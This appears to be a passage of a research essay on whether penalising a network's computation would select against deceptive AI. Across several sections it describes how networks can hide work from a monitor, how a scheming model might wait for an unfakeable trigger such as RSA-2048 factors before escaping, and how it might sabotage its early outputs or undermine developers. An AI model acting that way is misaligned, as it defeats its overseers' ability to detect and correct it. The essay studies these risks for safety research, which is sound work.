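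That simpler method imposes a hard limit by setting all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every training step. The number of entries kept falls gradually during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remains. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of activations at many points in the network. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the tradeoff between capability and circuit size.

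They trained the models on Python code and looked for circuits in 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. A node in these circuits is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. At equal performance on the tasks, the circuits of a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

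Part of this reduction probably comes from counting each non-zero weight as an edge. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense network has 100 non-zero weights between them, while a sparse network has far fewer. However, the string circuit also has few nodes, which suggests that the sparse models do these tasks in simpler ways too.

To find the circuits, Gao and colleagues trained a different set of masks after the model's weights were fixed, with the objective

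task loss + c × k,

where k is the number of nodes kept. The search for good settings began with c = 0.0001, at which a node earns its place only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001. They needed 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. This objective does penalise circuit size, but it shapes the masks and leaves the network's program as it was.

With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives both smaller circuits and lower loss. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar capability, so a developer who adopted this method to reduce computation would use far more. Graphics processors are built for dense blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros.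 Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Training on more data lowered the overall loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Limits on attention may take less compute to add, because they can be applied to models that are already trained. Senthil Kumar describes 2025 work by Florent Draye and colleagues, who trained such models further so that each token exchanged information with fewer others. The largest reduction they report is a circuit with 97 times fewer edges, so typical reductions may be much smaller.

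### A circuit-size penalty in training

Senthil Kumar comes closest to what Colognese proposed, because he trains a network to shrink a measured circuit. He treats each attention head and feed-forward block as one component, which gives 2,041 edges in GPT-2 and up to 43,993 in the largest of the other seven models. His method, Circuit Condensation, works on one behaviour at a time in rounds:

1. Estimate how much each remaining edge matters to the behaviour.
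2. Close the 30% that matter least, by giving them activations from a prompt with a different answer.
3. Train a small LoRA adapter so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's predictions.
4. Accept the round only if accuracy on the behaviour is within five percentage points of the full model's and the perplexity on other text (a measure of prediction error) has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

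Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those that the best standard search found in the unmodified models. When Senthil Kumar repeated the procedure without training the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times larger, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. The median run took about three hours on one graphics processor. Shrinking the circuit of a single behaviour made the models substantially worse at predicting text in general. Perplexity on text not used in the procedure rose by a median of 9%, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by five to seven percentage points.

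The procedure has no λ. Senthil Kumar prefers a strict limit because performance tends to stay level for many rounds and then collapse after a single cut. With a penalty, the procedure might keep that cut because it makes the circuit smaller, whereas with a strict limit it has to undo the cut.

For comparison, Senthil Kumar also tested the penalty directly. He froze the original weights and trained the edge masks and the adapter together for 3,000 steps, with an L0 penalty on the number of open edges. In 20 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, no setting he tried produced a circuit that met the requirements for accuracy and general ability. In five of the other 12, the penalty produced a smaller circuit than condensation. For indirect-object identification in GPT-2, the penalty's circuit had 5 edges and condensation's had 58. For copying a repeated sequence in one of the Gemma models,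 the penalty's circuit had 213 edges and condensation's had 3. He tried only five penalty strengths in most cases, so a wider search might have succeeded more often.

This experiment shows that a circuit-size penalty can sometimes reshape a trained model. The penalty covers one behaviour at a time, and its measure of circuit size leaves out the computation inside each head, each feed-forward block and the adapter. Colognese's proposed penalty would apply to everything the network does, during its original training. I have not found a published experiment of that kind, although one may exist.

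As the table shows, the other methods mostly penalise or limit the computation that the design permits. Penalties on steps and tokens vary with the input, but a step adds the same penalty whether the program uses all of its computation or hardly any.

| Method | What it counts | Permitted or measured inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller networks | Weights in the architecture | Permitted |
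| Pondering, adaptive computation time, PonderNet | Steps run | Permitted, input by input if the network chooses when to stop |
| Early exit | Layers run | Permitted, input by input |
| Length penalties | Tokens written | Permitted, input by input |
| L0 masks on weights, weight-sparse transformers | Weights left on | Permitted |
| Sparse activations | Activations kept at each point | Permitted |
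| Sparse attention | Connections between tokens | Permitted |
| Pruning masks on a frozen model | Nodes that a task needs | Measured, but the program does not change |
| Circuit Condensation | Edges that a behaviour needs | Measured, with a limit in place of a penalty |
| Masks and adapter trained together | Edges that a behaviour needs | Measured and penalised |

The table omits parameter components because no experiment seems to have added a count of them to a network's own training loss. VPD penalises the importance of its subcomponents, but this penalty trains only the decomposition while the network stays fixed. Using it as a speed prior would require letting the penalty change the network's weights too, and updating the decomposition often enough to stay accurate as the weights change.

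## Checking that training reduced the computation and not only the measurement

Researchers usually test a measure of computation on networks that training never rewarded for a low reading. Those tests reveal little about how the measure will behave inside a loss. Let W be the computation a program really uses and H the part of it that the measure overlooks, so that the reading is C = W − H. The penalty is then

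λ × C = λ × W − λ × H.

The loss falls by λ for each unit of work that the network either stops doing or moves to a place the measure doesn't cover. Ordinary training doesn't reward a larger H, so C can follow W closely until the penalty is added.

Suppose the penalty is λ = 0.001 per unit of measured work, and removing ten units would raise the task loss by 0.015. The penalty would fall by only 0.010, so training keeps the work. If moving those ten units to where the measurement misses them raises the task loss by 0.002, the total loss falls by 0.008. Measured work then drops by ten units, although the program computes as much as before. A stronger penalty doesn't solve this. At λ = 0.002, removing the work lowers the total loss by 0.005, but moving it lowers the total loss by 0.018.

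### Where the work can go

Where computation can go uncounted depends on the measure. Depth falls when work moves from successive layers into a single layer, even if the amount of work stays the same. For example, computing parity with a tree of gates instead of a chain makes the circuit shallower but doesn't reduce the number of gates.

If the developer counts the distinct parameter components used over a whole text, a step that the network carries out at ten positions adds no more to the count than a step it carries out once. The count may also fall because one component takes on several jobs, as in computation in superposition.

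If the penalty applies to average computation per token, a model can also lower it by adding tokens that use little computation. Suppose a model writes ten tokens and uses 200 units on each. If it adds ten filler tokens at 50 units each, the average falls from 200 to 125 while the total rises from 2,000 to 2,500.

Memory is a less clear case. Suppose a program needs a plan that takes 500 units to work out. If it stores the plan and looks it up on each of 1,000 tasks, using 5 units each time, planning takes an average of 5.5 units per task instead of 500. The lower reading is correct, because the program does compute less. But Colognese wants the penalty to discourage deceptive planning, and he notes in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* that memory weakens this effect, especially memory that persists between training episodes. Stored answers to the training tasks, like those of the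 memoriser in the three-program example, lower the reading in a similar way.

A network can also lower its measured computation by rescaling its activations. In a forum discussion of adaptive computation time, one commenter pointed out that later steps could enlarge their outputs to offset their low halting weights. If the second step has a weight of 0.1, it can contribute as much as before by making its output ten times larger. A penalty on the weighted number of steps would then be based on 1.1 steps, even though the program depends on both. Another commenter doubted that this would be easy when all the steps share the same parameters, and the first replied that the network might count its steps and scale its output to match. PonderNet's objective is less vulnerable to this problem because a larger output does not give a step's prediction more weight in the loss.

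Colognese describes a case in which the measurement overstates the computation a task needs. In an early-exit network, a program that is already deceptive might sabotage its own early stages to get more time to think, for example by leaving out a key detail until it has worked out all the others. Suppose a task needs six layers and the program withholds the detail until layer nine. Every output before layer nine is poor, so a developer who relaxes the penalty until performance is satisfactory will allow nine layers, three more than the task needs. The penalty on late outputs works against this behaviour, so the program would have to resist training to keep it up. If a separate model predicts how many runs each task needs, Colognese suggests training it offline, where a deceptive program can't influence it.

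### Earlier penalties on explanations

Researchers have put interpretability measures into the loss before, though they measured the importance of inputs rather than computation. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output scores into a part β that comes from chosen features of the input and a part that comes from everything else. Their penalty is

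λ × Σ |β − target|,

where the developer sets the target. They call the method contextual decomposition explanation penalization, or CDEP.

Rieger and colleagues trained networks to recognise skin cancer in photographs. About half of the harmless cases showed a coloured patch on the skin and none of the cancers did, so an ordinary network learned to look for patches. The researchers then added a penalty on any measured contribution from the patches. On test images without patches, this raised the F1 score (which combines missed cancers and false alarms, where 1 is best) from 0.56 to 0.61. Removing the images with patches from the training data, with no penalty, gave 0.59, so most of the gain did not require the penalty.

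The gains were larger when the researchers planted the misleading signal themselves. They gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the penalty only partly overcame the reliance on colour. When the misleading signal was a grey patch in the corner, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 97.2%. In film reviews with planted words, it rose from 56.6% to 75.4%.

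Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, penalised the pattern of importance across inputs rather than setting a target for each input. One penalty encouraged neighbouring pixels to have similar importance. On a standard set of small photographs, this more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but reduced accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. Another penalty encouraged related genes to have similar importance and improved predictions of how leukaemia cells respond to drugs. This improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced the map of related genes with a random one, which is good evidence that it came from the biological knowledge and not just from adding a penalty.

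Erion and colleagues' sparsity penalty is the closest to a penalty on computation, because it rewards a network for relying on few inputs. When trained on only 100 patients, networks with this penalty were sparser and predicted ten-year survival more accurately than networks with penalties on their weights. Erion and colleagues explain that an input with small weights in the first layer can still have a strong effect. For example, dividing such a weight by 100 and multiplying a later one by 100 leaves the output unchanged. Gradients are also unreliable where the output has levelled off, and Erion and colleagues conclude that penalties on gradients often fail to change how a network makes its decisions. Rieger and colleagues also found that a gradient penalty in the skin cancer task lowered the F1 score on images without patches from 0.56 to 0.46.

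Rieger and colleagues said that Erion and colleagues' method was too slow to compare on the skin cancer images. In a revised version of their paper, Erion and colleagues attribute the reported difference in efficiency to errors in Rieger and colleagues' re-implementation, and say their method often trains faster than CDEP.

These results show that a penalty on an interpretability measure can change what a network relies on, at least in small networks. But the researchers knew that patches and colours were irrelevant, and they could test the network on images where the false clue was missing or reversed. A developer who penalises computation would lack this advantage, because nobody knows in advance how much computation a task needs.

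### The dispute over interpretability in training

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) notes that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target, because networks can learn to change the reading without changing the behaviour. Critics call training against a monitor "the most forbidden technique". The argument became heated in February 2026, when Goodfire, the company that developed VPD, proposed using interpretability to guide what a model learns from each training example in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

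In the essay's example, a model trains on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate, and learns both the maths and the style. Interpretability tools can split the training update into parts with labels such as "pirate speech", so a developer could in principle keep the maths and discard the rest. Goodfire warns that removing the direction for pirate speech from every update eventually fails, because training on the data still rewards the style and the model learns another way to produce it. The company aims to avoid working against backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradients, and claims to have algorithms that select what the model learns within that constraint.

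It also describes a method for reducing hallucinations in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training cannot earn a better reward by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire reports that in its own experiments the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The method would not work for a penalty on computation, because a probe on a frozen copy can detect a false statement in a text but can't measure how much computation another network used to write it.

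Satya Benson's *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) summarises the critics' case that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique. A commenter accepts that choosing among parts of an update differs structurally from penalising bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference matters.

Neel Nanda's *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026) argues that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and that whether internal measures are worse proxies than behaviour is an empirical question. Nanda expects gradient descent to find the easiest solution, so a measure has to be very robust if a model can only do well by breaking it, but can be much less robust if an acceptable alternative works almost as well. Commenters replied that developers need at least one detector that has never been used in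 training, because otherwise they can't tell whether bad behaviour has gone or has only become harder to see. One of them also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides problems, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

Nanda is more concerned about methods that regularly retrain the interpretability tool, for example every 100 steps, than about training against a frozen probe. Researchers could probably train a new probe after training against a frozen one, but regular retraining might produce models that no such tool can read. This concern applies to penalties on circuit size, which require finding the circuit again throughout training. One commenter saw no reason why refreshing a probe should be riskier than using it in the first place, and nobody in the discussion had experiments to settle this.

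In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop* (2026), Steven Byrnes accepts the critics' argument for language models but describes an exception. He argues that beliefs and desires are in separate places in the human brain and change in different ways, so a reward that depends on someone's beliefs can alter their desires without directly altering those beliefs. Byrnes later added that such a system could still learn to repeat an evasive plan if it found one by chance. His exception does not apply to a penalty on computation, because training changes the same weights that the measure depends on.

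Even supporters of training on interpretability accept part of the objection. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) calls such training the most promising path but acknowledges that some versions would ruin developers' ability to interpret the model. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), the real problem is training on every reliable method, which leaves none for testing. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. The training tools have to use little compute, but the tests can be slow and thorough because they only need to run before deployment. The company concedes that tools which share an assumption about how networks store information may all fail together.

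### Five checks

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation* that claims from interpretability should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The developer can decide before training which results would refute the claim that a penalty reduced a network's computation. She also needs a control network with the same architecture, data and random starts, trained without the penalty. The checks below start with the comparison that takes the least work on a finished network and end with repeating the whole experiment.

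1. **Use a second measure that is not in the loss.** It should rest on different assumptions, and it should be one that would have to fall if the claim were true. Rieger and colleagues did something similar when they inspected their networks with another explanation method, which also gave the patches less importance. The claim fails if the penalised reading falls and the second one stays level or rises.
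2. **Delete the parts that the measure calls unused.** The developer removes them from the network altogether, so that the hardware no longer runs them, and makes no other change. If a part adds a constant, she keeps the constant. The claim fails if the task loss rises by more than the margin she set beforehand, or if she could delete just as much from the control.
3. **Retrain at the smaller size.** She trains a new network with the shape that remains after the deletion. If it can't reach the same loss, the larger network may have needed the missing parts, though a small network can also fail because it is harder to train. If it succeeds, the task fits in the smaller size, but this doesn't prove that the larger network was using so little.
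4. **Test on held-out distributions.** These should differ from the training data in kind, like the digits with inverted colours. The claim of an equally good but cheaper program fails if the penalised network gets much worse than the control, or if its computation rises sharply on the new inputs.
5. **Repeat everything with several seeds.** The claim fails if the difference between penalised and control networks is no larger than the differences among the controls.

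The number of seeds can determine whether a drop in the readings is distinguishable from chance. Suppose readings vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the penalty lowers the average by 8. With three networks in each group, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/3), or about 8.2, so the drop could easily be chance. With 30 in each group, the standard error is about 2.6, and the drop is more than three times that. Rieger and colleagues averaged over three runs for skin cancer and thirty for the coloured digits.

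A check loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the penalty until the network passes. If a network that only hides its computation has a 5% chance of passing, and she tries 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing for generalisation during training, as Colognese suggests, has the same drawback, because those test distributions are then no longer held out. The developer should keep at least one measure and one distribution to use only once, at the end.

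### When two measures disagree

Suppose a developer trains a network whose 12 layers contain 85 million weights, and penalises its effective depth as measured by a logit lens criterion. As a second measure, she counts the weights in the smallest set she can find that keeps the loss within 0.02 of the full network's. All the numbers are invented.

| | Control | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 2.00 | 2.01 |
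| Effective depth (in the loss) | 10 | 6 |
| Weights needed (not in the loss) | 24 million | 36 million |
| Task loss after deleting layers 7 to 12 | 3.40 | 2.03 |
| Loss on longer problems | 2.20 | 2.90 |

The depth reading fell by 40%, but the number of weights needed rose by 50%. One explanation is that the network only learned to make a rough version of its answer readable at layer 6 and kept computing in the layers above. Deleting the upper six layers hardly changes the loss, which rules this out. If the loss had jumped to 2.60, the depth reading would have been wrong.

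The penalised network therefore runs a shallower program, and both measures are accurate for what they count. At two operations per weight, the program needs about 72 million operations per token, compared with 48 million for the control. Training has so far achieved the developer's goal if she wanted less serial work, but not if she wanted less total computation.

The poor result on longer problems suggests that the penalised network uses its extra weights to store answers. To check whether six layers are too few for a general method, the developer trains a new six-layer network without a penalty. It reaches a loss of 2.02 on the task and 2.25 on the longer problems, so a general method fits in six layers, and the penalty led training to a different program. For this task, she would have done better to train the smaller network from the start.

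She then repeats the experiment with five seeds. The depth reading falls every time. In four runs, the number of weights needed goes up and the network does badly on longer problems. In the fifth, the number of weights falls to 20 million and the network does as well as the control. The penalty can therefore lead to a program that uses less computation by both measures, but she could not have identified that run from the depth reading alone.

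## Whether penalising computation would select against deception

A penalty that really reduces computation is useful to Colognese only if the cheaper program is also the honest one. His argument that it will be has five premises:

1. A deceptive program performs the training task as well as an honest one would.
2. To do this it also reasons about training. It works out that good performance serves its own aim, and it watches for a chance to act on that aim.
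3. This reasoning adds to the computation that the penalty measures.
4. Some honest program does the task equally well, at no greater cost, without this reasoning.
5. Of two programs that perform equally well, training finds the one with the smaller penalty.

Fixed runtime, idle planning and the slack that a maximum speed prior leaves on easy tasks are all reasons to doubt that the penalty registers the reasoning. The objections below apply even if the developer has a good measure of computation.

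In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up the extreme case by asking whether the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A daemon solves the problem only because this serves its own ends. He suspected that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon, because if a daemon reasons at length about whether to solve the problem, a smaller circuit could have the answer "yes" built in and would never decide otherwise.

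Christiano did not have a proof. One obstacle is that the daemon's reasoning may be hard to separate from its work on the task, in the extreme case because of encryption. Then no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into the smaller circuit, even if that circuit exists. Training has the same difficulty, since it also has to find the honest program.

The later discussion includes a counterexample to the premise that honesty takes no more computation than deception. The task is to predict what a person would say after thinking for n minutes, where n is at most ten. An honest circuit simulates all ten minutes and uses a selector to return the answer at minute n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always returns the answer at minute ten. This circuit is still right throughout training if the simulated person deliberately sticks to the answer he had at minute n. On inputs that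 could not come from training, he is free to use the remaining minutes for something else.

### Speed and simplicity together

Trained networks are already somewhat biased towards short descriptions, so Shavit considers this bias together with a bias towards speed in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*. He compares three programs that each search for the action that best serves a goal.

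| Program | What it stores | What it works out on every task | Description length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A goal close to the training objective | The best action | Baseline | Baseline |
| Simple deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | Why it should do well in training, what the training objective is, and the best action | Shorter | Much longer |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals, and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, and the best action | Slightly longer | Slightly longer |

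The fast deceptive program has a longer description than the honest one and takes more time, so it scores worse however the developer weighs the two. The simple deceptive program has a shorter description but takes more time, so the result depends on how heavily time is weighted against length. Suppose the honest program uses 1,000 bits to store the training objective, while the simple deceptive program spends 50 units of time per task working it out. The honest program scores better if a unit of time counts for more than 20 bits.

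Shavit expects storing a fact to incur a smaller penalty than searching for it at most reasonable rates, because a search must consider several wrong candidates before finding the right one. He points to chess programs, where it takes an exponential increase in computing power to make up for a few years of improvements to the stored heuristics. He calls this intuition vague. A commenter doubts the comparison's assumption that training would produce a search procedure with the goal as a separate part. Shavit replies that his argument would be stronger if the goal were a large set of heuristics built into the search.

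Shavit's case covers deception that arises because training favours a simple goal. A program might instead pick up a wrong goal early on, before it understands that it is in training, and later behave well to protect that goal. Training changes weights in small steps from their current values, so it may never reach an honest program that uses slightly less computation. Shavit accepts that this could happen, but he expects the penalty to put pressure on such a program, which would have to resist it, for instance by storing information outside its weights.

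### How large the cost is

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning of a scheming model into three kinds. The model has to decide to play along with training and check whether it is time to escape or take over. It may also undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by inserting flaws into the code it writes.

Deciding probably takes little computation, and his estimate of 0.1% covers only this step. Checking is harder when developers set traps, because a model that acts on a false opportunity gives itself away, while one that puts too much effort into checking does worse at its task. Undermining probably takes the most computation, since the model has to invent cover stories and keep them consistent, much as a murderer has to make up where he was on the night of the murder when an innocent person could simply remember.

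Carlsmith weighs this extra computation against the advantage of a simpler goal. He supposes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. A schemer would then save at most 0.0001% of the parameters but spend 0.1% of the computation on scheming, and he guesses that the computation matters more. The thousandfold difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two percentages measure different things and nobody knows how training trades one off against the other. Carlsmith also thinks that other factors, such as how early the developer stops training, could easily outweigh both.

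An explicit penalty makes the amount of computation matter more, but perhaps not enough to select against deception. If the penalty makes up a tenth of the total loss, a program that computes 0.1% less lowers the loss by 0.01%. A tiny difference in task performance could outweigh that.

Storing conclusions in memory, which Colognese already saw as a weakness, also reduces the computation that deception needs. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger uses this point to dispute the premise that a deceptive program has to reason about training each time. Carlsmith thinks the decision to behave well is easier to store than the result of the check, which the program may have to repeat. A stored decision takes up weights, so the deceptive program loses some of its advantage in simplicity. Training might keep the stored decision, which produces the good behaviour, and remove the aim that led to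 it.

The check can take very little computation if the program waits for a sign that developers can't fake during training. The standard example is the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Anyone can verify proposed factors by multiplying them, but finding them is too hard for developers. With ordinary methods, the verification takes about a thousand multiplications of 32-bit numbers. That is less than a ten-millionth of the 14 billion operations that a 7-billion-weight transformer performs per token, although a neural network would probably multiply less efficiently. A penalty would have to be extremely precise to detect the check.

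A deceptive program can save computation by waiting for an obvious opportunity to escape, but Carlsmith points out that one may not arise before the program has helped people close off its chances of escape. The deceptive programs that use the least computation may therefore also be the least able to act, though a developer could hardly count on this.

### A time penalty for honest answers

Hubinger wrote his post partly in reply to a proposal about honest reporting in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagine an AI with two parts: a predictor, which predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show, and a reporter, which answers questions about what the predictor knows.

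Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator reads from the predictor's activations whether the diamond is there. A human imitator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, so ordinary training can't distinguish them, but their answers differ when a thief has faked the camera's view.

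A penalty on computation might favour the translator, because the imitator has to simulate a person's reasoning to answer even one question, which seems like much more work than looking up a fact. But the person's model of the world has a fixed size, while the predictor's can grow. If the predictor tracks 10^13 variables, the translator may have to examine a great many of them for each answer, and the imitator could be faster.

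Christiano, Cotra and Xu partly answer this by arguing that in difficult cases nobody can finish the reasoning, so a reporter's accuracy depends on how much computation it uses. The translator has an advantage because it can reuse the predictor's work, and this advantage may grow with the predictor. The argument fails if the imitator can answer the training questions perfectly, because the computation it needs then stays constant. They leave open whether a clever choice of training data could prevent this.

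They also consider penalising the reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads. This should favour the translator, because the predictor has to determine whether the diamond is gone before it can compute the final video. Their counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with it, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but computing whether he actually steals it takes longer. A reporter that answers as soon as either question is settled will say the diamond is safe without waiting for the second result, so in this case the penalty favours the misleading reporter over the honest one.

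Hubinger thinks a time penalty fails mainly because the translator has to score better than every other possible reporter. A penalty on time alone favours lookup tables, so the developer has to penalise description length too. The translator may then score worse than the imitator because it is much more complex. He makes the same objection to the argument about deception, because an honest program may need a longer description and nobody knows whether it saves enough time to make up for that.

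Shavit and Hubinger thus disagree about the exchange rate between speed and simplicity. Shavit's argument that storing facts takes few resources is plausible for one short goal, but he has not measured the rate in any network. Circuit size combines speed and simplicity at a fixed rate, which the developer could not adjust. Hubinger sees no strong reason to think that rate is right or wrong. On balance, he expects a bias towards speed to increase safety, at some risk to performance.

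### Programs that search for programs

Hubinger's most distinctive objection is that the program that uses the least computation may not be honest. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), he considers tasks that come with their own training data, such as classifying an image using labelled examples. Given enough such tasks, a circuit that learns from the examples may be smaller than one that stores every solution. The circuit that learns searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it. That policy may be deceptive even if the rest of the circuit is not.

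The construction turns many tasks into one:

1. Take a set of tasks, and let M be the smallest circuit whose average performance on them reaches a required level.
2. Assume that M searches for a policy on each task, and that on at least one task it finds and runs a deceptive one.
3. Combine the tasks into a single large task. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays there.
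4. Performance on the large task equals average performance on the original tasks, so M is also the smallest circuit that reaches the required level on the large task.
5. In some episodes of the large task M runs the deceptive policy, so the smallest circuit for this task behaves deceptively.

A commenter observed that the proof uses no property of deception and doesn't require the circuit to perform search. The proof would work equally well for any other behaviour that M shows on one of the tasks. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is only as plausible as the assumption that M runs a deceptive policy on at least one task.

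Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would search. They argued that pressure towards less computation should remove the search for the same reason that it removes deception, leaving only the policy that the search would have found. Hubinger replied that a table of policies would grow too large. He would be surprised, for example, if anything could find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function much faster than gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table would fail on that problem, but still expected a collection of good heuristics to beat a general search. Nobody has settled this for realistic tasks.

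If the circuit does search, the penalty falls on the whole process, most of which is the search. Its running time is roughly

r = n × (m + f + l) + f*,

where n is the number of candidates it tries. It takes time m to generate a candidate, f to run it and l to score it, and f* is the time to run the chosen program on the task. Suppose each trial takes 100 steps in total. An honest program that runs in 90 steps is the 1,000th candidate, and a deceptive one that runs in 100 steps is the 10th. Finding and running the honest program takes 100,090 steps, compared with 1,100 for the deceptive one. A penalty on total time favours the search that stops at the deceptive program, although the honest program is faster.

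Hubinger expects the programs that are easiest to find to be simple ones, so a speed prior on the outer program could become a simplicity prior on the inner one. Preventing this would require the fastest search to select for fast programs itself. Alignment researchers call this requirement forwarding, because the search has to pass the bias on to whatever it finds. The ideal is a fixed point, a bias under which the best search applies the same bias.

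James Lucassen spent the summer of 2022 looking for one, with Hubinger as his mentor, and none of his approaches gave a usable answer. He began with dovetailing, a simple way to search through an endless list of programs when some of them never halt. In each round, the search adds the next program on the list and runs every program added so far for one more step. A program in position p that needs t steps finishes in round

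p + t − 1.

An honest program in position 500 that needs 90 steps finishes in round 589. A deceptive one in position 20 that needs 400 steps finishes in round 419, so the search returns it even though it takes over four times as long to run. If the search adds ten programs per round instead of one, the honest program finishes in round 139 and the deceptive one in round 401. Dovetailing therefore has its own exchange rate between speed and simplicity, set by the ratio of steps to new programs. (The list goes from short programs to long ones, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, so each extra bit of length roughly doubles a program's position.)

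Forwarding requires the outer bias to favour a dovetailing search with the same exchange rate as its own. Lucassen found that the search's storage requirements and running time vary too erratically for this. Storing the ratio 50/100 takes about one bit, because it reduces to 1/2, but storing 50/101 takes about twelve. The running time depends on where the successful programs are on the list. A slight change in the outer bias can therefore make a completely different search the best one, and he saw no reason to expect repeated searches to settle on a fixed point. The model is also very simple, and a strong speed prior would probably favour a better-informed search than dovetailing.

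The circuit-tree proposal does seem to work. It allows each gate to send its output to only one other gate. Different parts of the circuit then can't share any work, so the smallest circuit for a combined task must consist of the smallest circuits for its parts. But the circuit must also recalculate every intermediate result each time it needs it, and even a circuit that adds two bits normally uses some results twice. Lucassen thinks the restriction would probably prevent generalisation.

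He also considered giving the program a tool for testing candidates that would add little to the measured computation, so that f* would make up more of the total. The program could misuse the tool by disguising other calculations as candidates, and generating candidates would still add to the total. In another scheme, the program could output another program, and so on, with the penalty applying only to the last one. If the first program knows the input, it can work out the answer without penalty and output a program that just prints it.

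Hubinger acknowledges that the forwarding problem may apply to simplicity as well as speed, since the simplest search need not look for the simplest program. Because of this problem, a penalty on computation does not guarantee honesty, though it may still help with networks that run no inner search.

### What lying costs in language models

Psychologists have found that people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models that reason in writing show a similar effect. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", who answers without regard for the truth. The models gave at least 99.9% correct answers as truth-tellers and at least 96% wrong answers as liars,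 and the analysis excluded the answers that didn't fit these two roles.

| Model | Reduction in reasoning tokens, truth-teller against liar | Reduction, truth-teller against bullshitter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% | 75.3% |

Lying took Qwen about three times as many tokens as telling the truth. The figures for Gemma exclude answers it gave without reasoning, which made up 28.4% of its answers as a truth-teller and 5.8% as a liar.

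The bullshitter results make the cause less clear. Morales and colleagues predicted that bullshitters would use the fewest tokens, because they need neither find the truth nor suppress it, but they used about as many as liars, or more. The researchers say they can't rule out that some of the extra tokens come from working out an unusual role, or from going against training that encourages honesty. In some of the liars' reasoning, the models identified the right answer, excluded it and then chose among the three wrong ones, which does fit the theory.

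Even if lying really took extra computation, that would not directly support Colognese's argument. His deceptive program answers correctly throughout training, so the extra computation would go into deciding to answer correctly. The liars in this experiment were also openly following their instructions.

The evidence that lying uses more of a network's layers than telling the truth is weak. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict from each layer whether a model would answer "True" or "False". Accuracy peaked at around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, whether the model was told to be honest or to deceive. By this measure, an instructed lie needs about as many layers as a true answer.

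A lie may still use more of the computation within those layers. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B with the logit lens and ablation. When they told it to lie, candidate lies such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia appeared at the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. Ablating the feed-forward blocks at these tokens, in roughly the first 15 layers, often made the model tell the truth. Information about the subject of the question moved to these tokens at around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie followed at layers 11 and 12. The result moved to the last token at around layer 13. The same interventions did not reveal this pattern when the model answered truthfully.

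The hardware processes the formatting tokens whether or not the model lies, so lying adds nothing to the operation count, but an effect-based measure could register the difference. Huan and colleagues also found that ablating 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate of its ordinary errors. However, lying may require components other than these 12 heads, and the study does not compare them with the smallest circuit for a true answer, so it doesn't show how many more components a lie needs than a true answer does.

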